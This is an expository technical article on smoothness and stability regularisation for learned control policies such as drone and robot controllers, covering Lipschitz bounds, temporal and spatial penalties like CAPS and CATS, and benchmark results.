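# Smoothness and Stability Regularisation of Learned Control Policies

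## Why learned controllers overreact to small changes in what they sense

A learned control policy is a neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands, typically tens or hundreds of times a second. Engineers train such policies to fly drones, steer cars and move robot arms. A small change in a trained network's input often causes a large change in its action, which makes the motor commands jitter or swing back and forth. Smoothness regularisation methods discourage this, usually by adding a term to the training objective or by restricting the network's design. Stability is a related subject, concerned with whether small disturbances to the network and machine together stay small.

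### The control loop

Control engineers call the machine being controlled the plant. At each step, sensors measure the plant's state (its position, velocity, orientation and anything else that determines how it will move), the policy maps the measurement to an action, and actuators, usually motors, apply the action. The plant and policy form a closed loop because each action affects the next measurement, and therefore the next action. The measurements never exactly match the true state, and the difference is called observation noise.

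*How to Train your Quadrotor* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) describes such a loop on a racing drone. The pilot's stick sets a desired rate of rotation about each of three axes, and a gyroscope measures the actual rates. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units takes in the measured rates, their latest change, their difference from the desired rates and its own previous output, and outputs four motor signals. It occupies 12 kilobytes and runs about 730 times a second. Traditionally, a PID controller does this job, using a formula that computes the command from the tracking error, the error's running total and its rate of change.

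Reinforcement learning is one of two ways to train a policy. A designer writes a reward, a number that scores each moment of behaviour, and an algorithm adjusts the network by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) puts this in the notation of control theory. The plant, which is the system being controlled, follows xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ), where x is the state, u is the action the policy chooses from x, and w is an outside disturbance. Training looks for the network weights that maximise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Much of this training happens in simulation, since a half-trained policy could wreck the hardware. The objective does not include smoothness or stability unless the designer writes them into the reward.

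A controller can instead learn from demonstrations. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form, a person operates the robot while a computer records observations and actions, and a network learns to predict each action from the observation. For *Smooth Action Chunking via Movement-Primitive Representations for Imitation Learning*, Nomura, Osa and colleagues (2026) collected up to 100 demonstrations per task on a two-armed robot. Their networks predicted actions in chunks of 50, covering one second of motion, and were queried again every 25 steps. The standard version of this design produces jerky commands both within a chunk, because nothing forces neighbouring predicted steps to vary smoothly, and between chunks, because a new chunk need not begin where the old one was heading.

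### A tracking task with no noise

Learned controllers can overreact even when their sensors are perfect. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, using a one-dimensional task with no noise or complicated physics. The policy observes the gap sₜ = gₜ − cₜ between a goal and the current position, and its action adds directly to the position, so that cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + aₜ. The ideal action equals the gap, so if the goal lies 0.1 to the right, the policy should move 0.1 to the right. TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, instead produced a nearly two-valued policy, full left or full right, and the other algorithms they tried gave similar results.

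The two-valued policy oscillates because it cannot make small corrections. Suppose actions range from −1 to 1 and the gap is 0.1. The ideal policy outputs 0.1, which closes the gap. The two-valued policy outputs 1, overshoots, and leaves a gap of −0.9. It then outputs −1, which brings the gap back to 0.1, and the cycle repeats.

Mysore and colleagues suggest that training settles on this behaviour because oscillation learned early acts as a local optimum that later training fails to escape, though this is their impression, not a tested result. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) give a more general reason. If the plant's motion depends linearly on the action *a*, and the reward does not penalise effort, then the quantity that the best action maximises at each instant is a straight line in *a*. A sloping line over the interval from −1 to 1 peaks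 at one end, so the optimal policy uses the extreme actions, which control theorists call bang-bang control. A penalty proportional to *a*² bends the line into a curve whose peak can lie between the extremes. On simulated benchmarks, including walking and running robots, Seyde and colleagues found that policies free to choose any action often chose the extremes anyway, and that policies allowed only the extremes generally earned about as much reward.

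That account applies to tasks where abrupt action is best. In the tracking task, the ideal policy near the goal is a straight line of slope one, so abrupt action is not best there. Some of the overreaction must therefore come from the learning process itself.

### What oscillation does to hardware

Oscillating commands do no harm in a simulator, but they heat up a real motor. Mysore and colleagues flew a drone with the best controller from their group's earlier Neuroflight project and compared it with a tuned PID controller. Tracking was nearly equal, with mean errors of 5.19 and 5.01 degrees per second, but the learned controller drew 22.87 amperes and the PID controller 8.07. The learned controller's motor signals oscillated at around 330 hertz. Of the dozens of agents that Neuroflight had trained in simulation, only one could be controlled in flight, even though the project's designers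 had already tried adding a penalty on abrupt motor changes to the reward.

Other groups report the same kinds of damage. *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Quadrotor Low-Level Control* (2025) lists overheating and mechanical failure among the possible results of oscillating motor signals. *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (Lee, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) adds higher energy use, worn actuators and fatigue from vibration. On the robot arm that Nomura and colleagues used, jerky commands cause visible vibration and repeatedly exceed the arm's speed limit. The controller then clips the commands, and the arm stalls for a moment. The problem persists despite better algorithms. *POISE* (November 2026) still starts from the observation that policies earning high rewards oscillate at high frequency.

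### Lipschitz constants and the policy Jacobian

The Lipschitz constant puts a number on overreaction. A function f has a Lipschitz bound of γ if, for every pair of inputs x₁ and x₂,

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ γ ‖x₁ − x₂‖,

where the double bars denote the length of a vector. The smallest γ that works is the global Lipschitz constant. Restrict the pairs to a small neighbourhood of one input, and the smallest γ is the local Lipschitz constant there.

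The ideal tracking policy, a = s, has a constant of 1 everywhere. A continuous stand-in for the two-valued policy is a = tanh(50s), which rises from nearly −1 to nearly 1 as the gap passes through zero. Moving the gap from −0.02 to 0.02 changes the action from −0.76 to 0.76, a ratio of 38. The slope at zero is 50, which is the global constant. At a gap of 0.1, the action is close to 1 and the local constant is about 0.009. A policy can therefore be almost insensitive over most of its inputs but extremely sensitive in a thin band. A tracking controller should operate mostly within that band, because its task is to keep the gap near zero.

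With several inputs and outputs, the slope becomes a matrix, the policy Jacobian J. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which action component i changes with input component j. For example, a lane-keeping policy might take a car's sideways offset and heading error, in suitable units, and return one steering command, with J = [1 10]. A change of 0.1 in offset then changes the steering by 0.1, while a change of 0.1 in heading error changes it by 1. The norm ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which J can scale an input change, here √(1² + 10²) ≈ 10.05. For a differentiable policy, the norm at a point equals the local Lipschitz constant there, and its largest value over all inputs is the global one. *LipsNet*, a network design from 2023, is based on the diagnosis that a high Lipschitz constant causes consecutive actions to differ greatly when the state has barely changed.

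The Jacobian also shows one way in which training by reward produces sensitivity. Algorithms such as TD3 train a second network, the critic, to estimate the total future reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s, and then push the policy towards the action at which Q peaks. Lee and colleagues differentiate the condition for a peak with respect to the state and obtain

J = −(∂²Q/∂a²)⁻¹ (∂²Q/∂s∂a).

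J is the rate at which the critic's slope with respect to the action changes with the state, divided by how sharply the critic curves at its peak. For example, if Q = s·a − ½ka², the peak is at a = s/k, so the policy has slope 1 when k = 1 and slope 100 when k = 0.01, where the peak is nearly flat. When the critic gives many actions similar values, a tiny change in state moves the best action a long way. However, the formula requires a properly curved peak, and Lee and colleagues found that unmodified critics met their curvature condition in only 14 to 47 per cent of visited states. The formula therefore explains why policies tend to overreact, but it does not bound the sensitivity of policies trained in practice.

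### Two sources of jitter

Song, Chen and colleagues, in *LipsNet++*, trace fluctuating actions to two causes: observation noise, and a policy that is itself not smooth. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, express the distinction as an inequality. Write the observation as o = s + ε, the true state plus noise, and the action as a = π(o). By the chain rule the action changes at the rate

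da/dt = J(o) ds/dt + J(o) dε/dt.

The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, and J stretches no vector by more than ‖J‖. Hence

‖da/dt‖ ≤ ‖J(o) ds/dt‖ + ‖J(o)‖ · ‖dε/dt‖.

The term ‖J(o) ds/dt‖ measures how strongly the policy responds as the plant moves along its trajectory. A policy that keeps this term small has temporal smoothness, meaning that successive actions differ little. The direction of noise is unpredictable, so the noise term uses the norm ‖J(o)‖ to cover the worst case. A policy that keeps this norm small has spatial smoothness, meaning that nearby inputs produce similar actions, whichever direction they differ in.

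If the earlier car with J = [1 10] drifts sideways at 0.2 units a second while its heading error stays steady, its own motion changes the steering command by only 0.2 a second. If the heading sensor's error also changes at 0.3 units a second, the steering command changes by up to 3 a second more. The policy is smooth in time along this path but rough in space, and a simulator with perfect sensors would not reveal the roughness while the car stayed on that path.

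A small ‖J‖ limits both terms, because ‖J ds/dt‖ cannot exceed ‖J‖ · ‖ds/dt‖. But it limits the policy's response to changes in every direction, including those where a quick reaction earns reward.

Real controllers act in steps, so the derivative becomes a difference, which without noise is π(sₜ₊₁) − π(sₜ) ≈ J(sₜ)(sₜ₊₁ − sₜ). Doubling the control rate roughly halves the distance the plant moves between readings. But if the noise in each reading is independent of the last, the jump in noise between readings stays the same size, so at hundreds of steps a second noise can easily dominate the change between readings. Mysore and colleagues also noticed that networks that act much faster than the plant's own dynamics seemed more prone to learn jittery behaviour.

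Ahn and colleagues measured how noise affects ordinary policies on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained the policies with PPO, another standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and then added random errors of up to half of each sensor reading's usual standard deviation. Their jitter score, which gives more weight to higher frequencies in the action signal, rose from 1.16 without noise to 1.94 under the heaviest noise, while the reward fell from 2,658 to 1,343. Even with perfect sensors, the score was 60 per cent of its value under the heaviest noise, so cleaner sensors would leave much of the jitter in place.

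The inequality treats the plant's motion as an external input, but in a closed loop the policy helps to cause that motion. In the tracking task, the swings in position and action drive each other, with the noise term at zero throughout. A bound on how fast the action changes for a given motion does not determine whether such a cycle will grow or die away.

The inequality also leaves out timing. In *JitterVLA*, Ogunwoye, Seyidov and colleagues (2026) replayed identical commands to a simulated point mass and varied only when the commands arrived. Constant delays of 0, 200 and 400 milliseconds left the near-peak jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) at about 534 m/s³. Irregular delays with a spread of 200 milliseconds raised it to 623. Irregular delays between the network and the motor can thus turn a sensible sequence of actions into abrupt motion, and no change to the policy's Jacobian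 would fix that.

### Smooth, stable, robust and safe

Smoothness describes a policy's commands, while stability, robustness and safety describe how the plant behaves under those commands, so a smooth policy can lack any of the three. For example, a policy that outputs zero for every input has a Lipschitz constant of 0, but a drone using it would fall.

Smoother policies are more robust in some tasks, but the effect is weak in others. Barbara and colleagues trained policies to swing a simulated pendulum upright and hold it there. With a delay of 0.1 seconds in the control loop, a policy with a Lipschitz bound of 4 could keep the pendulum up, but an unconstrained policy could not. Seyde and colleagues degraded the sensors of simulated robots with noise, delays and dropped signals, and found that policies restricted to extreme actions coped about as well as ordinary ones, perhaps because the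 robot's own dynamics smooth out the jumps. That comparison is limited because the ordinary policies also mostly chose extreme actions. Still, when Seyde and colleagues penalised large and fast-changing actions, the resulting gaits were only slightly more robust.

A policy is smooth if small changes in its input, whether along a trajectory or in any direction, produce small changes in its action. A closed loop, which is the plant and policy together, is stable if small disturbances to it stay small or die out. A policy is robust to noise if the plant still does its task when sensor readings are wrong by up to a stated amount. A system is safe if the plant never enters a state its designers have ruled out, such as a collision.

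## Smoothness over time

The most direct way to make successive actions similar is to penalise the difference between them during training. Mysore and colleagues did this in 2020 with Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS). Later methods mostly vary what they compare each action with.

### The CAPS objective

Let J(π) stand for whatever the reinforcement-learning algorithm maximises when it updates the policy, such as the critic's estimate of future reward. CAPS maximises

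J(π) − λ_T L_T − λ_S L_S,

where

L_T = ‖π(sₜ) − π(sₜ₊₁)‖ and L_S = ‖π(sₜ) − π(s̄ₜ)‖.

The temporal term L_T is the distance between the policy's actions at two consecutive states. The spatial term L_S compares the action at sₜ with the action at s̄ₜ, an artificial state that the algorithm samples from a normal distribution around sₜ. The spread of that distribution reflects the expected sensor noise. The weights λ_T and λ_S set how much estimated reward the algorithm gives up for smoothness.

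At each update, the algorithm takes a batch of recorded state pairs, runs the current network on both states in each pair, and adjusts the weights to bring the two outputs closer together while also raising J. In the noise-free tracking task described earlier, where TD3 learned to push full left or full right, adding the CAPS terms produced a policy close to the ideal straight line.

### A score for smoothness

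Mysore and colleagues also needed a way to compare policies. Neural networks often spread their jitter over many frequencies, so the height of the largest peak is a poor measure. They used

Sm = (2 / (n fₛ)) Σᵢ Mᵢ fᵢ, with i running from 1 to n.

A Fourier transform splits the recorded action signal into n waves. fᵢ is the frequency of wave i, Mᵢ is its amplitude, and fₛ is the number of actions per second. Lower scores mean smoother control. For example, suppose a policy acts 100 times a second and the transform returns 50 waves, at 1 to 50 hertz. A wave of amplitude 1 adds 0.0004 to the score at 1 hertz and 0.016 at 40 hertz.

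Because the score multiplies frequency by amplitude, it also falls when a policy moves less. A policy with constant output scores zero, so the score is of little use without the reward. Scores are not comparable across tasks or papers. For PPO without smoothing on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, Mysore and colleagues report about 0.006, while Ahn and colleagues report 1.46.

### The 2020 benchmarks and drone flights

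Mysore and colleagues tested CAPS on four simulated tasks with four algorithms, training eleven agents for each combination. The smoothness score, where lower is smoother, improved in all sixteen combinations. Reward fell most clearly on Pendulum, where a weak motor must swing a pole upright and rewards closer to zero are better. With TD3, the smoothness score fell from 0.0439 to 0.0059, but the reward fell from −153 to −173. With DDPG, a predecessor of TD3, the reward fell from −146 to −188. The smoother policies took longer to reach the goal. On Ant, however, the average reward rose with all four algorithms.

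They then flew the policies on a racing drone and compared them with the best Neuroflight controller, whose reward already penalised abrupt motor changes.

| Controller | Tracking error (degrees/s) | Current (amperes) | Sm × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| Temporal term only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Spatial term only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
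| CAPS, both terms | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

CAPS used almost 80 per cent less power than Neuroflight and was 96 per cent smoother. All ten CAPS agents could fly, and training needed a tenth of the data. Its tracking error nearly doubled but stayed within what Mysore and colleagues considered acceptable for flight. The experiment also changed the reward, which for CAPS contained only tracking error and a minimum thrust, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

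The policies with only the temporal term tracked better than those with only the spatial term, but their score rose about twentyfold between simulation and flight, from 0.056 to 1.10 in the table's units. With both terms, it rose about eightfold. Mysore and colleagues concluded that a real machine needs both. These results shaped later methods, which mostly kept a spatial term alongside the temporal one.

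### Why not put the penalty in the reward?

A designer could instead subtract a multiple of ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖ from the reward at every step. The critic must then learn to predict these deductions along with the rest of the reward, and they affect the policy only through the critic's estimates. With CAPS, the penalty is a known function of the network's weights, so the algorithm can compute its gradient directly.

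*Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021) reports that moving the smoothness penalty from the reward to the policy update gave the critic a simpler quantity to learn and helped the drone's controller learn faster.

Reward penalties are especially risky when the task's own reward is sparse (rarely given). In *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021) trained simulated cars to choose among discrete actions such as changing lane or braking, and deducted 0.05 from the reward whenever the action changed. This reduced switching on a two-way road but backfired at an intersection. They suspect that the penalty led the policies to a poor local optimum there because the reward was sparse.

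Seyde and colleagues saw a starker failure when they combined sparse rewards with a penalty on large actions. Ordinary policies stopped exploring and ended with a return (total reward over an episode) of zero. A penalty on changes in action carries the same risk. Either penalty applies immediately, while the reward comes only after exploration, so doing almost nothing looks best.

Even with frequent rewards, the weight is hard to set. *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies* (Christmann, Luo and colleagues, 2024) notes that too large a weight can produce a policy that barely acts, and too small a weight may have no effect.

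Moving the penalty into the policy update does not remove this problem. In Christmann and colleagues' tests, CAPS cut the smoothness score by about two-thirds on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, but the return fell from 170 to −117. With weights a tenth as large, CAPS left the scores almost unchanged on three simulated tasks with a four-legged robot. The advantage of CAPS over a reward penalty is therefore a more direct training signal, and the designer still has to choose how much return to give up for smoothness.

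### Penalising zigzags but not steady change

CAPS penalises every change of action, including useful ones. The action sequences 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0, 1, 0, 1 both change by 1 at each step, so the temporal term of CAPS is the same for both, although the first is a steady ramp and the second is jitter.

Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, proposed Grad-CAPS, which penalises changes in the action difference:

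‖(aₜ₊₁ − aₜ) − (aₜ − aₜ₋₁)‖.

This is 0 throughout the ramp and 2 at each turn of the zigzag.

A policy can still lower this penalty by shrinking all its movements. Lee, Cao and colleagues therefore divide by the net displacement aₜ₊₁ − aₜ₋₁. For example, changes of +15 then −10 give a raw penalty of 25, and changes of +3 then −2 give 5. Dividing by their displacements, 5 and 1, makes both penalties 5. To avoid dividing by nearly zero, the final formula instead multiplies the raw penalty by tanh(1/displacement), which never exceeds 1. If an action component ranges from −1 to 1, its displacement is at most 2, so this factor stays between 0.46 and 1. Small zigzags therefore still incur small penalties, and the formula loses much of the intended correction for scale.

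In one experiment, policies had to follow a cosine wave. Without a penalty, the average reward was −16.6. The temporal term of CAPS lowered it to −20.7 by flattening the response, while Grad-CAPS raised it to −14.2. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, CAPS cut the average action change by 39 per cent and the return by 22 per cent. Grad-CAPS kept the full return but cut the average action change by only 10 per cent, and some of its advantage in return probably comes from smoothing less. A simulated car-racing task gives better evidence for Grad-CAPS, which had both the highest reward and the smallest action changes.

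### Comparing an action with its prediction

A different weakness of CAPS's spatial term is that it uses artificial states the plant may never visit. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, instead treat two states as similar if the plant could have reached either from the same preceding state. Their method, ASAP, adds a second output to the policy network. At state sₜ₋₁, this output predicts the action the policy will take one step later. Training moves the prediction towards the actual action π(sₜ), and separately moves π(sₜ) towards the prediction.

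The two movements have separate weights, and each treats the other output as fixed. Since the plant can reach many states from sₜ₋₁, the prediction approximates the average action over those states. Pulling each action towards this average reduces the differences between the actions. The method needs some randomness, from either the plant or exploration. If sₜ₋₁ always led to the same next state, a perfect predictor would match the action exactly and the term would penalise nothing.

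ASAP also includes the Grad-CAPS term. Across six simulated tasks, ASAP cut the smoothness score by an average of 43 per cent with PPO and 28 per cent with SAC, another standard algorithm. In Kwak and Hwang's ablation, most of the reduction came from the temporal Grad-CAPS term. On Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, PPO scored 1.709 without smoothing, 0.241 with the Grad-CAPS term alone and 0.179 with full ASAP, which adds the prediction term.

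In a more realistic simulation of a robot arm reaching for a target, ASAP reduced the average position error from 0.90 to 0.62 centimetres. When the arm had to lift a cube, some training runs failed to learn the task properly. Kwak and Hwang attribute this to the smoothing terms restricting exploration.

### Is the policy the right place to intervene?

Lee, Kwak and colleagues, whose formula related a policy's sensitivity to the shape of its critic, argue that penalties on the policy don't address the cause of that sensitivity, which lies in the critic. If the critic's preferred action changes abruptly between neighbouring states, the reward term of the update pushes the policy's actions in those states apart while the penalty pushes them together. The policy settles on a compromise that earns less reward.

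Their alternative, PAVE, regularises the critic. It limits how much the critic's slope with respect to the action changes between nearby or consecutive states, and it keeps the critic's peak from flattening. PAVE made policies about as smooth as the policy-side penalties did, which supports the diagnosis but is not a reason to abandon the penalties. Changing when the penalty applies, which is part of Ahn and colleagues' approach, might also ease the conflict between reward and penalty.

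### How a temporal penalty can act across inputs

Ahn and colleagues dropped the spatial term in their method, Conditioning for Action using only Temporal Smoothness (CATS). An apparent objection is that a penalty along the plant's path should do nothing about noise that pushes the observation off that path. They begin their answer with a short proof.

Let μ(s) be the policy's action at s without exploration noise. The temporal penalty is the average squared difference over transitions from s to s′:

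L_T = E‖μ(s) − μ(s′)‖².

Now pick a next state s′, and draw two states u and v independently from the states that lead to it. The spatial effect is

L_S = E‖μ(u) − μ(v)‖².

The proposition is that L_S ≤ 2L_T. To prove it, fix s′ and let m be the average action over the states that lead there. Let V be the average squared distance of those actions from m. Two standard facts about variance then give

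E‖μ(u) − μ(s′)‖² = V + ‖m − μ(s′)‖² and E‖μ(u) − μ(v)‖² = 2V.

Averaging over all s′ gives L_T = ½L_S + E‖m − μ(s′)‖². The last term cannot be negative, so the bound follows.

For example, suppose two equally likely states lead to s′, with actions 0 and 1, and the action at s′ is 0.5. Each transition has a squared difference of 0.25, so L_T = 0.25. Two independent draws pick different states half the time, and the squared difference between their actions is then 1, so L_S = 0.5, twice the penalty L_T. Pulling both actions towards the action at s′ also pulls them towards each other.

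The bound covers only states that share a next state, and only on average, so it does not bound the policy's Lipschitz constant. To get from the proof to spatial smoothness, Ahn and colleagues also hypothesise that nearby states often lead to overlapping sets of next states.

They tested both steps. First, they searched millions of recorded transitions for groups with nearly the same next state and compared the policy's actions at the preceding states. With PPO on Hopper, the average squared difference between these actions was 0.384 without smoothing and 0.006 with CATS. Next, they added noise to observations and measured how much the actions changed. CATS was about as insensitive to the noise as several methods with explicit spatial penalties, except on LunarLander with SAC. The second test matters more because the noise did not depend on whether states shared a next state.

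### Raising the penalty gradually

CATS also increases the penalty during training. The policy update minimises

L_RL + (k/K) λ L_T,

where L_RL is the algorithm's usual loss, k is the number of steps taken so far, K is the total planned and λ is the final weight. The penalty starts at zero, so the policy can find rewarding behaviour before the pressure to smooth it becomes strong. Christmann and colleagues had suggested scheduling the weights after two of their combined methods failed on LunarLander, perhaps because the policies got stuck optimising smoothness too early.

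Ahn and colleagues compared the ramp with constant weights. On Ant with SAC, the return was 3,656 without smoothing, 2,572 with the full weight throughout, 3,129 with half the weight throughout and 4,251 with the ramp. The half-weight and ramped policies had similar smoothness scores, 0.532 and 0.557. The ramp gave the best return of the three schedules in five of six settings. Early smoothing can help, though. The fixed-wing controller learned faster partly because the penalty favoured gentle control from the start, which helped it discover how to stabilise the aircraft.

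### Results without noise

The main comparison covers five simulated tasks, with ten training runs for each entry. Each cell gives the return (higher is better), then the smoothness score (lower is better). Walker is a simulated two-legged robot.

| Task | No smoothing | CAPS | Grad-CAPS | ASAP | CATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO | 1,411 / 1.464 | 1,873 / 1.222 | 2,354 / 1.180 | 2,807 / 1.111 | 2,973 / 0.127 |
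| Hopper, PPO | 2,658 / 1.162 | 2,440 / 0.471 | 3,309 / 0.578 | 2,780 / 0.441 | 3,002 / 0.222 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 221 / 0.209 | 206 / 0.214 | 218 / 0.215 | 191 / 0.213 | 227 / 0.194 |
| Pendulum, PPO | −218 / 0.469 | −175 / 0.421 | −191 / 0.451 | −223 / 0.449 | −184 / 0.343 |
| Walker, PPO | 3,510 / 1.682 | 3,626 / 0.505 | 3,384 / 0.626 | 3,754 / 0.490 | 4,071 / 0.407 |
| Ant, SAC | 3,656 / 2.286 | 3,482 / 2.264 | 3,609 / 1.940 | 3,588 / 1.383 | 4,251 / 0.557 |
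| Hopper, SAC | 2,656 / 1.507 | 2,856 / 1.235 | 2,978 / 0.898 | 3,014 / 0.655 | 3,046 / 0.259 |
| LunarLander, SAC | 276 / 0.424 | 269 / 0.355 | 250 / 0.371 | 276 / 0.248 | 278 / 0.196 |
| Pendulum, SAC | −149 / 0.984 | −177 / 0.376 | −149 / 0.504 | −148 / 0.485 | −149 / 0.291 |
| Walker, SAC | 4,189 / 1.268 | 4,651 / 1.178 | 4,381 / 0.905 | 4,466 / 0.795 | 4,714 / 0.419 |

CATS reduced the score by 63 per cent on average, and by 91 per cent on Ant with PPO. In every row, its average return was at least as high as without smoothing. Many of the differences in return are smaller than the uncertainty, so it is safer to conclude that CATS causes no measurable loss than that it improves return. On Pendulum with SAC, CAPS still reduces reward, as it did in 2020, while CATS is smoother with essentially no loss of reward.

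Tuning may explain part of the gap. Ahn and colleagues tuned CATS on these tasks, choosing the smoothest setting that kept the return acceptable, but ran CAPS, Grad-CAPS and ASAP with settings from earlier work. A separate experiment on Hopper and Walker avoids some of this problem by comparing returns at matched smoothness. They strengthened each penalty until the policies reached smoothness scores of about 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The temporal term of CAPS, its spatial term and LipsNet++, a design that penalises the policy Jacobian, gave similar returns under moderate smoothing. Under strong smoothing, the temporal term kept substantially more of the return. This experiment is the best evidence for the choice of penalty because it separates that choice from the ramp.

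### Results with noise

Ahn and colleagues then ran the noise test described earlier on the smoothed policies. The heaviest noise in that test shifts each reading by up to half its usual standard deviation.

| Task, heaviest noise | No smoothing | CAPS | ASAP | CATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 1,343 / 1.936 | 1,500 / 1.005 | 1,343 / 0.929 | 1,743 / 0.627 |
| Walker, PPO | 1,652 / 2.307 | 2,398 / 0.961 | 2,079 / 1.203 | 2,427 / 1.116 |
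| Hopper, SAC | 1,114 / 2.501 | 1,063 / 1.882 | 1,427 / 1.843 | 1,846 / 1.429 |
| Walker, SAC | 2,902 / 2.591 | 3,082 / 2.258 | 2,987 / 2.091 | 3,583 / 1.710 |

CATS beat the policy without smoothing on both measures at every noise level, but it protected only partly against noise. On Hopper with SAC, its score rose from 0.259 to 1.429 and its return fell by 39 per cent. On Walker with PPO, CAPS was smoother than CATS once noise reached 0.3 standard deviations, which suggests that an explicit spatial term can still help when noise is heavy.

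Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the spatial effect depends on overlap between next-state distributions and may weaken where the overlap is small. They tried to widen the effect on LunarLander and Pendulum by adding random noise to the next state inside the penalty. The policies became less sensitive, but their returns fell. Requiring similar actions across a wider set of states brings back the drawback that CATS avoids by penalising changes only along the plant's path.

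### Trials on a real arm

In the last experiment, Ahn and colleagues transferred policies whose inputs included camera images from simulation to a Franka robot arm. For each method, they deployed the policy with the best success rate in simulation. One task was to reach a target and stay near it for one second, and the other was to place a cube that the arm already held.

| Real-robot result | PPO | CAPS | CATS |
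|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, within 5 cm | 2.8% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Reach, within 10 cm | 8.3% | 50.0% | 72.2% |
| Reach, smoothness score | 6.104 | 0.081 | 0.105 |
| Place cube, success | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Place cube, smoothness score | 0.977 | 0.094 | 0.088 |

Both penalties almost eliminated the large oscillations that kept the PPO policy from settling near its target. The evidence that CATS beats CAPS is weaker, since each method had only 36 reaching trials and 10 cube trials, and the cube results differ by one success. CATS came within 5 centimetres of the target in every simulated trial, but in only 6 of 36 trials on the real arm. Its motion on the real arm was still smooth, so jitter was only part of the transfer problem.

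## Smoothness across inputs

Temporal penalties reduce a policy's sensitivity mainly along the plant's trajectory. A more direct approach is to limit the policy Jacobian, so that a small sensor error in any direction produces only a small error in the action. Some methods add a training term that penalises steep slopes, which usually makes the policy smoother but does not set a maximum slope. Other methods build the network so that its slope cannot exceed a fixed bound, whatever weights it learns.

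### Penalising the slope

In *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) used a slope penalty to train humanoid robots to walk. They had noticed that policies trained with smoothness rewards, such as deductions for fast joint movement, also had smaller slopes, even though the training did not target the slope. Their method replaces those rewards with the slope penalty.

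The policy outputs a probability distribution π(a|s) over actions, and training draws actions from it in order to explore. Chen and colleagues start from a strict constraint: the slope of the log-probability with respect to the state, ∇ₛ log π(a|s), must have length at most K for every state and action. Checking every state is infeasible, so they average over the states and actions that the policy produces during training. They then turn the constraint into a penalty with a fixed weight λ and drop the constant K. Training maximises the usual reward objective minus

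λ E‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖².

Despite the name "Lipschitz-constrained", no bound remains.

When the distribution is normal, with mean μ(s) and a constant standard deviation σ in each action component, the penalty equals λ/σ² times the sum of the squared entries of μ's Jacobian. For the lane-keeping policy with J = [1 10], that sum is 101, so with λ = 1 the penalty is 101 when σ = 1 and about 25 when σ = 2. Training can therefore lower the penalty either by making the mean action less sensitive to the state or by increasing σ, which widens exploration but leaves that sensitivity unchanged.

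Chen and colleagues trained each policy three times and tested it in 1,000 simulated environments for ten seconds. They measured action jitter as the third derivative of the action over time.

| Method | Action jitter | Energy | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 42.19 | 42.68 | 28.87 |
| Low-pass filter on actions | 7.86 | 32.83 | 24.98 |
| Smoothness rewards | 5.74 | 25.92 | 26.56 |
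| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.001 | 3.69 | 27.09 | 26.32 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.002 | 3.21 | 24.57 | 26.03 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.005 | 2.10 | 26.24 | 23.92 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.17 | 5.89 | 16.11 |

At λ = 0.002, the penalty cut jitter by 92 per cent and return by 10 per cent. At five times that weight, jitter almost vanished, but average joint speed fell by about three-quarters. The method replaces a set of reward weights with one number, which the designer still has to tune.

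The penalty must also cover all of the policy's inputs. These policies received past observations as well as the current one. When Chen and colleagues penalised only the slope with respect to the current observation, jitter rose from 3.21 to 7.16, because the action could still jump as the past observations changed.

The policies then ran without further training on real robots, from the 0.85-metre Berkeley Humanoid to the human-sized Fourier GR1 and Unitree H1. The robots walked over irregular ground and recovered from pushes. A later humanoid walking method, *DAMP* (2026), adds the same penalty to PPO.

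### Smoothing a neighbourhood

The slope at one input can be small even when a steep region is nearby. The policy a = tanh(50s) from the tracking example has a slope of only 0.009 at a gap of 0.1, so a gradient penalty there is close to zero. A sensor error of 0.1 could still drop the action from 1 to 0.

Kobayashi (2022), in *L2C2*, compares actions at states a finite distance apart. The spatial term of CAPS does this too, but its fixed spread may reach states that need a different action. L2C2 takes the size of the neighbourhood from the plant's motion. For each recorded step from s to s′, it draws a comparison state

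s̃ = s + u(s′ − s),

choosing u separately for each component, typically between −1 and 1. The samples fill a box centred on s with s′ at one corner. The penalty is the difference between the policy's outputs at s and s̃, divided by their distance within the box. A similar term smooths the critic.

The box has no width in any dimension where the plant's state did not change. If a car drifts sideways with a steady heading, L2C2 never varies the heading at that step, so it does not make the policy less sensitive to noise in the heading sensor there. If the recorded heading included sensor noise, the box would have some width in that dimension.

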